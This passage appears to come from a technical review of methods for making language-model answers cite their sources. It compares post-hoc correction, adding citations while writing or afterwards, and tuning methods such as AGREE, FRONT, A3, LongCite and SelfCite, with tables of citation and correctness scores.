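Deleting a correct claim loses information, but rewriting it can introduce an error. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how often this happens in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages retrieved from European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that the smaller model judged to contradict the guidelines, in up to three rounds. Three runs with each of four versions of the search produced 1,920 final answers.

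The researchers went through all 606 claims flagged in the first round, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones that they classed as true errors:

| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guidelines, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

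Only 45% to 51% of the flagged claims were wrong, depending on the search method. Most of the wrong claims were nearly correct, with errors such as a slightly wrong threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly, and such claims are hard to tell from correct ones.

Many flagged claims recurred across runs, and grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims. The checker had wrongly flagged 75 of these, so the rewriting model had to "fix" statements that were already right. It turned 15 of them into errors and weakened another 17 until the checker no longer flagged them. Of the 59 claims that really were wrong, rewriting corrected 38 and made 4 wrong in a new way.

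Of the 1,920 final answers, 32 (1.7%) contained a true error that the checker still flagged. Those answers contained 49 true errors, 17 of which (35%) were introduced during correction. But the 1.7% is low partly because it excludes errors the checker missed. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the results suggest that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that would be about 450 errors, or roughly one for every four answers.

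In RARR, the agreement check protected the text from careless edits. These results show that the protection depends on the accuracy of the check, because a wrong verdict that leads to an edit is worse than no verdict. One possible safeguard is to edit a claim only when two different checkers flag it. When Masimov and colleagues gave the same claims and passages to GPT-5.4, it did not flag 45.5% of the claims that correction later made worse. Requiring agreement would have left those claims unedited, but it would also have missed the 18% of real errors that GPT-5.4 failed to confirm.

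Another safeguard is to let a person accept or reject each correction. The editor in *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) marks unsupported words, suggests replacements and shows the relevant evidence. In summaries by eight language models, it found about 40% of the erroneous words, and about 95% of the words it marked were errors. People checking news summaries found 62.2% of the erroneous words without the editor and 79.4% with it. The models are old, but the arrangement makes false alarms less harmful, because the user can reject a suggestion and leave the text unchanged.

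### Adding citations without changing a word

The most cautious method adds citations without changing the text, so preservation is perfect and no correct claim can become an error. But unsupported claims also stay in the answer, and a misplaced citation can make them more convincing.

Ye and colleagues tested two versions of this approach as baselines for AGREE. In both, the model first answers the question without seeing any passages. The simpler version, PostSearch, takes a set of passages retrieved for the question and links each claim to the most relevant one. It uses no entailment model, so a passage only has to be on topic. The other version, PostAttr, retrieves passages for each claim separately and uses an entailment model to pick the one that supports the claim best. The table shows their citation recall:

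| Test set | text-bison, PostSearch | text-bison, PostAttr | Llama, PostSearch | Llama, PostAttr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.7 | 31.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 |
| StrategyQA | 20.1 | 18.4 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| ASQA | 19.2 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 33.6 |
| QAMPARI | 16.2 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 28.9 |
| Enterprise | 15.9 | 20.1 | 13.4 | 18.7 |

On Natural Questions with text-bison, both versions scored far below few-shot prompting with passages (52.1) and AGREE (67.9). Choosing passages with an entailment model helped in most cases, but no passage can support a claim that the documents don't contain. Recall was also low on Enterprise, the set of customer-support questions. Ye and colleagues attributed this to the models having memorised too little of the specialised information these questions require.

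Citation precision equaled recall in nearly every case, as expected from their definitions when every sentence has exactly one citation. This suggests that neither version left a sentence uncited when the evidence was poor. Given the sentence about ratification and the four original passages, both would probably have repeated the original answer's mistake of citing the passage on the Treaty of Paris.

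The unedited passages in the RARR tests did no better, with attribution between 13.2% and 35.4%. The two studies differed in models, evidence and scoring, but in both, most sentences written from memory lacked a source that fully supported them.

### A comparison that favours citing afterwards

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, were more favourable to adding citations later and recommended it as the default for high-stakes uses. They compared four methods of each kind on four datasets, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their "correctness" metric combines citation precision and recall, measured against a list of reference citations, and their coverage metric is the share of those citations that appear in the response.

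The clearest comparison is between the two methods that add retrieval to a simple prompt and differ in when the model cites:

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing (%) | Correctness, citing afterwards (%) | Coverage, citing while writing (%) | Coverage, citing afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
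| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four datasets, but citing while writing scored higher on correctness on three of them. The more elaborate methods showed the same pattern. On ALCE, citing afterwards scored 42.2% for correctness, compared with 20.5% for citing while writing. On FEVER, citing while writing scored 93.7%, compared with 76.6% for citing afterwards, but it covered only 27.2% of the reference citations. People who checked 100 examples for each method and dataset preferred citing afterwards, and found every claim supported in 78% of its answers, compared with 69% for citing while writing.

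Some of the automatic scores are hard to interpret. When citations were added afterwards on ALCE, the retrieval method had a recall of 27.7% but a coverage of 62.0%, although the two measures are defined almost identically. On the same dataset, adding citations without retrieval had a correctness of 88.1%, far above the version with retrieval, even though Saxena and colleagues name retrieval as the main source of good citations. The human ratings are easier to trust, but they are averages over methods of very different quality.

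Several differences could explain why this comparison favours citing afterwards and AGREE's doesn't, including what the scores measure. Ye and colleagues measured whether the cited passage supports the sentence, while Saxena and colleagues' automatic scores measure whether the citation is on the reference list. That list may omit passages that support a sentence and include sources that don't support the particular sentence the model wrote.

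The texts to be cited also differ. On FEVER and REASONS, the system that cites afterwards receives a finished sentence for which a source is known to exist, so it only has to find that source and can't fail by having written something unsupportable. Ye and colleagues' baselines had to find support for whatever the model had remembered or invented.

The most important difference may be what the model could read while writing. Both of Ye and colleagues' baselines wrote their answers without passages, so they differ from AGREE both in when citations are added and in whether the model has the documents. In Saxena and colleagues' retrieval methods, the search came before the prompt in both cases, so the model may have had the passages even when it cited afterwards. AGREE's training data mix the two approaches, since the base model wrote answers with the passages in its input and the entailment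 model then added citations. The baselines' low scores are therefore evidence against answering from memory, but little evidence about whether it matters when citations are added.

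## What staying close costs in citation quality

Keeping a tuned model close to its base could limit the quality of its citations, because the base model's answers may be hard to support. Separately, improving the citations could make the answers worse, whether or not the model stays close to its base. Several studies measured the second effect, but only one includes an experiment that bears directly on the first.

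### The limit on selection

Selecting among samples can't return an answer that the base model never writes, no matter how many samples there are. In the example about American independence, suppose an ideal answer covers the vote, the Declaration, the treaty and Franklin's part in negotiating it, and the four passages support every sentence. If the base model writes this answer once in 100 tries, a set of four samples will include it 3.9% of the time, and a set of 64 will include it 47% of the time.

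This limit applies to the sentences in the training answers but not to AGREE's citations. The entailment model adds the citations, so answers from a base model that cites badly can still become well-cited training data.

The tuned model can also do better than the process that produced its training data. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that adds citations to finished answers about long documents. The pipeline's citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, was 65.8, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its output scored 72.0. Presumably the model learned general habits from many examples, including citing often enough, because the examples were filtered to favor answers with enough citations.

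Sampling again from the tuned model can raise the limit further, since each round selects from better answers. *SelfCite* reports three such rounds, with citation quality rising in every round and the largest gain in the first.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Ye and colleagues directly tested the effect of tuning on another model's answers. They tuned Llama-2-13B once on its own selected answers and once on those of text-bison, the stronger of their two models, using the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The last column shows text-bison's results after tuning on its own answers.

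| Test set | Citation recall: Llama, own answers | Citation recall: Llama, text-bison's answers | Citation recall: text-bison, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.5 | 59.1 | 67.9 |
| StrategyQA | 25.5 | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| ASQA | 50.2 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| QAMPARI | 40.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Enterprise | 50.6 | 48.1 | 55.8 |

On the four Wikipedia test sets, the borrowed answers closed between 49% and 63% of the gap to text-bison. On the customer-support questions in Enterprise, recall fell by 2.5 points but precision rose from 52.8 to 55.9. The drop in recall may be noise, or text-bison's way of answering Wikipedia questions may transfer less well to other documents.

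Correctness barely changed. It stayed at 47.9 on Natural Questions, fell from 65.0 to 64.4 on StrategyQA and from 35.7 to 35.2 on ASQA, and rose from 17.1 to 17.9 on QAMPARI.

Ye and colleagues didn't measure how far either tuned model had moved from the original Llama, so the gain of 8.6 points on Natural Questions may not show how much citation quality is lost by staying close. The model trained on text-bison's answers may not have moved farther than the other one. In *Retaining by Doing*, training on a larger model's answers sometimes caused less forgetting than training on the model's own answers.

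The two sets of training answers also differed in quality, and Ye and colleagues attributed the gain to the better grounding of text-bison's answers. A fairer test would match the two sets by grounding score and length, then compare the tuned models' citations and KL divergence from the base. If the gain disappeared, the problem would be that too few of Llama's own answers were good, and more samples or a stricter filter might solve it.

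Ye and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer a model's own answers, since owners of proprietary models may restrict the use of other models trained on their output.

### Two methods that borrow their answers

Later methods reached much higher citation scores by training on answers from stronger models. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, FRONT, in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT write cited answers to search questions and filtered out those that were uninformative or poorly supported, leaving about 8,000. They trained the student model to copy out supporting quotes before writing its answer, then used DPO to train it to prefer ChatGPT's answers to those of a small, weak model.

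In *A3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from documents instead of questions. For half of their data, GPT-4 summarised one passage and wrote a question that the summary would answer. For the rest, it wrote questions and cited answers that drew on several related passages. The researchers then used the entailment model from the *TRUE* project to remove every example with a citation F1 below 0.9, which left 13,225 of 31,823. A smaller set came from scientific papers, with answers by ByteDance's Doubao model. *A3* also has a DPO stage, in which most of the rejected answers are good answers with citations added, removed or changed.

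All three research groups tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tested it on ASQA with the same entailment model as judge:

| Training | Source of the answers | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (few-shot prompt) | – | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| AGREE | The model itself | 35.7 | 50.2 | 55.3 |
| AGREE | text-bison | 35.2 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on FRONT's data | ChatGPT | 40.9 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
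| FRONT, both stages | ChatGPT | 41.5 | 78.4 | 73.7 |
| A3, fine-tuning only | GPT-4 | 31.5 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| A3, both stages | GPT-4 | 31.7 | 82.3 | 82.5 |

Throughout the table, citations are better where the training answers are borrowed, but also where datasets are larger and filters are stricter. AGREE's training answers include unsupported sentences by design, which lowers recall. A3 discarded more than half of its examples, and Wang and colleagues found that filtering helped only when the threshold was high. FRONT and A3 started from the raw Llama 2 model, while AGREE started from the chat version. Applying the same strict filter to the base model's own samples might recover much of the difference, but would leave mostly easy questions in the training set.

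Training on a stronger model's answers doesn't guarantee better answers either. FRONT's correctness is almost 10 points higher than A3's, although both learned from leading models of their time. Many of A3's training answers summarise a single passage, which prepares it poorly for ASQA, where a good answer has to cover several readings of an ambiguous question.

A tuned model can exceed its teacher in citation quality, just as it can exceed its base model. FRONT's 7-billion-parameter student reached a citation F1 of 73.6 on ASQA, compared with 71.2 for ChatGPT, its teacher. On ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the student scored 56.9 and ChatGPT scored 48.2.

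### Where better citations cost correctness

The second stages of FRONT and A3 are a cleaner test of whether better citations harm the answers, because each starts from a model that can already cite. The table gives scores before and after DPO. Correctness on ASQA is the share of short reference answers that appear in the model's answer, and on ELI5 it is the share of reference claims that the model's answer supports.

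| Method and model | ASQA citation recall | ASQA correctness | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT, Llama-2-7B | 70.7 → 77.7 | 39.0 → 40.8 | 47.6 → 58.6 | 10.0 → 9.2 |
| FRONT, Llama-2-13B | 73.1 → 78.4 | 41.0 → 41.5 | 50.7 → 60.3 | 10.1 → 9.3 |
| A3, Llama-2-7B | 73.6 → 80.7 | 31.3 → 33.2 | 33.6 → 44.7 | 9.4 → 8.6 |
| A3, Llama-2-13B | 79.9 → 82.3 | 31.5 → 31.7 | 41.6 → 42.0 | 9.1 → 8.9 |
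| A3, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 → 82.7 | 31.3 → 32.5 | 40.4 → 48.8 | 7.6 → 7.4 |
| A3, Mistral-7B | 76.8 → 84.4 | 31.4 → 31.7 | 37.6 → 60.7 | 8.6 → 6.0 |

Citation recall rose in all 12 comparisons. Correctness rose every time on ASQA and fell every time on ELI5. Most of the individual changes in correctness are small enough to be noise, but their direction is consistent within each dataset. The largest gain in ELI5 recall, for Mistral, came with the largest loss of correctness.

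The passages probably explain the difference. ASQA's answers are facts that usually appear in Wikipedia, so following the passages more closely helps. ELI5's answers are explanations, and the retrieved web pages may contain few of the reference claims. When Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ELI5 questions from memory and added citations afterwards, it covered 18.8% of the reference claims, compared with 12.5% when it used the passages. But this lowered its citation recall from 49.4 to 14.6. On ASQA, answering from memory lowered correctness from 40.4 to 37.7. A model that learns to keep to its passages therefore leaves out useful knowledge when the passages are poor.

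FRONT is also weak on lists, as AGREE was. On QAMPARI, its second stage lowered correctness from 12.2 to 11.5 for the smaller model and from 13.9 to 11.9 for the larger. Huang and colleagues blamed the prose format of their training answers.

### LongCite's correctness ratio

Zhang and colleagues proposed a direct measure of what citing does to answers:

correctness ratio = C/C_plain × 100%

C is the model's correctness when it answers with citations, and C_plain is its correctness when it reads the same documents and answers without citing. GPT-4o rates both sets of answers with any citation marks removed. A ratio of C to C_plain below 100% means citing made the answers worse. The table gives averages over five sets of questions about long documents in English and Chinese. The ratios are also averages, so they can differ slightly from the ratio of the two scores beside them.

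| Model | With citations | Without citations | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.4 | 78.2 | 88 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted | 77.6 | 78.3 | 99 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat, prompted | 62.3 | 70.8 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 52.1 | 60.2 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted | 62.0 | 65.5 | 95 |
| LongCite-8B, tuned | 71.7 | 67.6 | 107 |
| LongCite-9B, tuned | 70.4 | 65.6 | 109 |

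All seven models that Zhang and colleagues prompted had average ratios below 100%. The researchers thought this was because the citation format differed too much from the examples in the models' earlier training. These models are now old, and newer ones may have had more training in citing.

For the tuned models, the scores without citations come from separate models trained on the same questions and answers with the citations left out. A ratio of 107% therefore means that including citations in the training data helped, but not that the tuned model beats the one people would otherwise use. LongCite-9B scored 70.4 with citations, while GLM-4-9B-chat, the developer's own tuned version of the same raw model, scored 70.8 without them.

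Much of the advantage also comes from one dataset, which asks for summaries of government reports. The 9-billion-parameter model trained without citations scored 46.4 on it, while GLM-4-9B-chat scored 61.6. Without that dataset, the average ratios for the two tuned models fall to between 104% and 105%.

Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand and found that the models trained without citations relied heavily on the beginning of a document. They suggested that citation numbers help a model keep track of which parts it has covered. This could help with long documents, but it would matter less with five short passages.

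They also compared ways of citing with GLM-4, without tuning it. When it read the whole document and cited as it wrote, its citation F1 was 65.4 and its ratio was 95%. When it read only about 40 retrieved sentences, F1 rose to 79.1 and the ratio fell to 79%. On the government reports, the second method had an F1 of 91.1 but a ratio of only 44%, because the retrieved sentences were easy to cite but too few to summarise a long report. Their pipeline avoided this loss by having GLM-4 answer normally and add citations afterwards, which kept the ratio at 100% with an F1 of 65.8.

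### Changing only the citations

*SelfCite* separates the citations from the answer completely. It starts with LongCite-8B and leaves every sentence of its answer as it is. For each sentence r, the model proposes ten sets of citations and keeps the one with the highest reward:

reward = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | D without E)

The reward is the natural log of the ratio between the model's probability of writing the sentence after reading only the cited text and its probability after reading only the rest of the document. If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, the reward is ln 20, or about 3.0. A good citation contains what the model needs to write the sentence, and the rest of the document doesn't.

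This selection raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. It can't change the answer's correctness, which stayed at 69.6, or add drift in its wording, but it also can't repair an unsupported sentence. On average, only 4.8 of the ten candidates were distinct.

The researchers then trained the model to produce the better citations directly, using SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with a reference model. The two answers in each pair differed only in their citations. F1 rose to 77.9, and correctness was 69.8. The model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the same questions and answers without citations scored 67.6 on correctness when it answered without citing. Applying the selection again to the trained model raised F1 to 79.1.

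Too much of this training made the citations worse. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several documents, F1 rose from 64.1 to 71.5 with 2,000 training examples but fell back to 64.4 with 8,000. The average citation grew from 106 to 195 tokens. The researchers suspected that the model had drifted because SimPO has no reference model to keep it close to where it started. If so, staying closer would have improved citation quality.

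Teaching a model to cite in the first place did more harm. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on automatically cited answers, its correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6. They attributed this to training data that, unlike LongCite's, lacked general instructions. SimPO then raised citation F1 from 65.7 to 69.9 and left correctness nearly unchanged at 64.7.

The starting score of 71.7 is puzzling because Zhang and colleagues reported 52.1 for the same model on the same benchmark, also with citations. That gap is larger than any effect of citing in either study, so it is only safe to compare scores within the same study.

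### When citation marks get in the way

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that training on cited answers can harm correctness. When they tuned Llama-3-8B on the same dataset with and without citations, the version trained without them gave more correct answers. They argue that a mark such as a bracketed number means little to a model from its earlier training, so learning to produce such marks draws attention away from the content and weakens the connection between the sentences on either side.

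Their remedy gives each mark a meaning:

1. Turn each citation mark into a single token.
2. Represent that token by the average of the vectors for the words in the cited passage, so that the model reads a rough summary of the passage wherever it has cited it.
3. Train a small classifier to decide whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, choose the passage whose average vector best matches the model's internal state.
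4. Train later words to pay more attention to earlier citations, with less weight on distant ones.

The table gives averages over ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, with QAMPARI's correctness shown separately. The last two rows use the same training data.

| Method | Citation F1 | Correctness | QAMPARI correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with passages | 35.3 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Prompting with extracted snippets | 48.5 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
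| FRONT | 50.3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.8 | 22.1 | 16.0 |
| C²-Cite | 53.2 | 24.3 | 13.8 |

Snippets improved citations but roughly halved correctness, probably because shortening removed information the answers needed. FRONT had much better citations than prompting but slightly lower average correctness. That drop came entirely from QAMPARI, as FRONT's answers were more correct than prompting's on ASQA and ELI5. C²-Cite improved both citations and correctness on average, but its QAMPARI answers were less correct than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

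The evidence that the remedy works is stronger than the evidence for the proposed cause, disruption by citation marks. When Yu and colleagues replaced the passage averages with ordinary token vectors, correctness on ASQA fell from 48.8 to 40.9, close to the 41.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. The averages clearly help, but they also give the model a second representation of each passage, which could improve answers even if citation marks caused no disruption.

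The result also conflicts with LongCite, where citations in the training data improved answers. The benefit of tracking coverage of a long document may outweigh the harm from adding citation marks, while five short passages leave little to track. Nobody has tested this by varying only document length.

### One model as teacher and judge

AGREE and A3 used the same entailment model to choose training answers and to score the results. Some of their measured gains could therefore come from unsupported sentences that the entailment model wrongly accepts.

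Wang and colleagues tried a different entailment model as the filter and kept the original as the judge. Citation recall on ASQA fell only from 81.5 to 81.0. This is only limited reassurance, because the sizes of the two datasets suggest that they replaced the filter only for the examples from scientific papers, about a tenth of the total.

FRONT provides better evidence that the gains don't come just from using the same checker for training and evaluation. Huang and colleagues trained their filter on human labels of full, partial and no support, and used the *TRUE* project's model only for evaluation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered answers still raised the 13-billion-parameter model's citation F1 on ASQA from 17.7 to 68.8. *SelfCite* also separates the two, taking its training rewards from the model's own probabilities and its evaluation scores from GPT-4o.

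A separate judge can still be wrong, especially about partial support. Ye and colleagues acknowledged that their checker favours full support and may teach the model to do the same. Zhang and colleagues instead gave half a point for partial support in recall, and counted a partly supporting citation as relevant in precision. They then had people label 1,064 statements and 909 citations from three models:

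| Model | Citation F1, people | Citation F1, GPT-4o | Citation F1, entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 30.8 |
| LongCite-8B | 82.6 | 67.4 | 42.0 |
| LongCite-9B | 75.8 | 63.6 | 47.1 |

GPT-4o was stricter than people but ranked the models in the same order. The entailment model reversed the order of the two tuned models. Its agreement with people on citation precision was 0.15, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the test material was in Chinese and some cited text contained unclear pronouns, so these results may understate how well the entailment model works on English Wikipedia passages. ALCE had reported good agreement with people on those passages.

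Other human checks were narrower. Three students rated 100 of A3's training examples and found 78% supportive, although the filter had required a citation F1 of at least 0.9. For FRONT, annotators judged whether the model's quotes came from the cited documents. The scores averaged 0.94 on ASQA, 0.92 on ELI5 and 0.86 on QAMPARI, where 1 means every quote was genuine. Even when a quote is genuine, the answer may not follow from it.

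Good citations also don't guarantee a correct answer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) tested a model that cites documents from memory and found a correct citation with a wrong answer in 6.2% of examples. In another 7%, the cited document supported the answer but wasn't the one on the reference list, so a score based on that list would have been too low. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) also considers whether the source is suitable, and reports a trade-off across AI providers between choosing suitable sources and representing them faithfully.

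Newer systems also score differently depending on the measure. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write cited reports. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92%. They calibrated their automatic judge against human review of 50 to 100 verdicts. Their method may be somewhat harsh, since it treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it.

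### Which methods measured distance

The table lists the comparison model's score first and the method's score second. The rows use different tests, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other. A blank means the researchers didn't report that measurement. RARR is included because its preservation score measures distance, though from the original text rather than from a model. Binary RAR is absent because it doesn't produce citations.

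| Method and comparison | Citation quality | Answer quality | Distance from the base model or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE, own answers, against few-shot prompting (Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions) | Recall 42.8 → 50.5 | 45.8 → 47.9 | |
| AGREE, text-bison's answers, against few-shot prompting (same model and test) | Recall 42.8 → 59.1 | 45.8 → 47.9 | |
| FRONT, against few-shot prompting (Llama-2-13B, ASQA) | F1 17.7 → 76.0 | 28.0 → 41.5 | |
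| A3, against the untuned model (Llama-2-13B, ASQA) | Recall 10.6 → 82.3 | 26.9 → 31.7 | |
| LongCite-8B, against training without citations | F1 72.0 after tuning | 67.6 → 71.7 | |
| *SelfCite*, selection only, against LongCite-8B | F1 73.8 → 77.5 | 69.6, unchanged | Zero for the answer's wording, by design |
| *SelfCite*, SimPO, against LongCite-8B | F1 73.8 → 77.9 | 69.6 → 69.8 | |
| C²-Cite, against ordinary fine-tuning (Llama-3-8B, three test sets) | F1 32.8 → 53.2 | 22.1 → 24.3 | |
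| RARR, against the unedited text (Natural Questions) | Attribution 35.4 → 43.4 | Correct short answer extracted about 5% more often | Preservation 83.1% |
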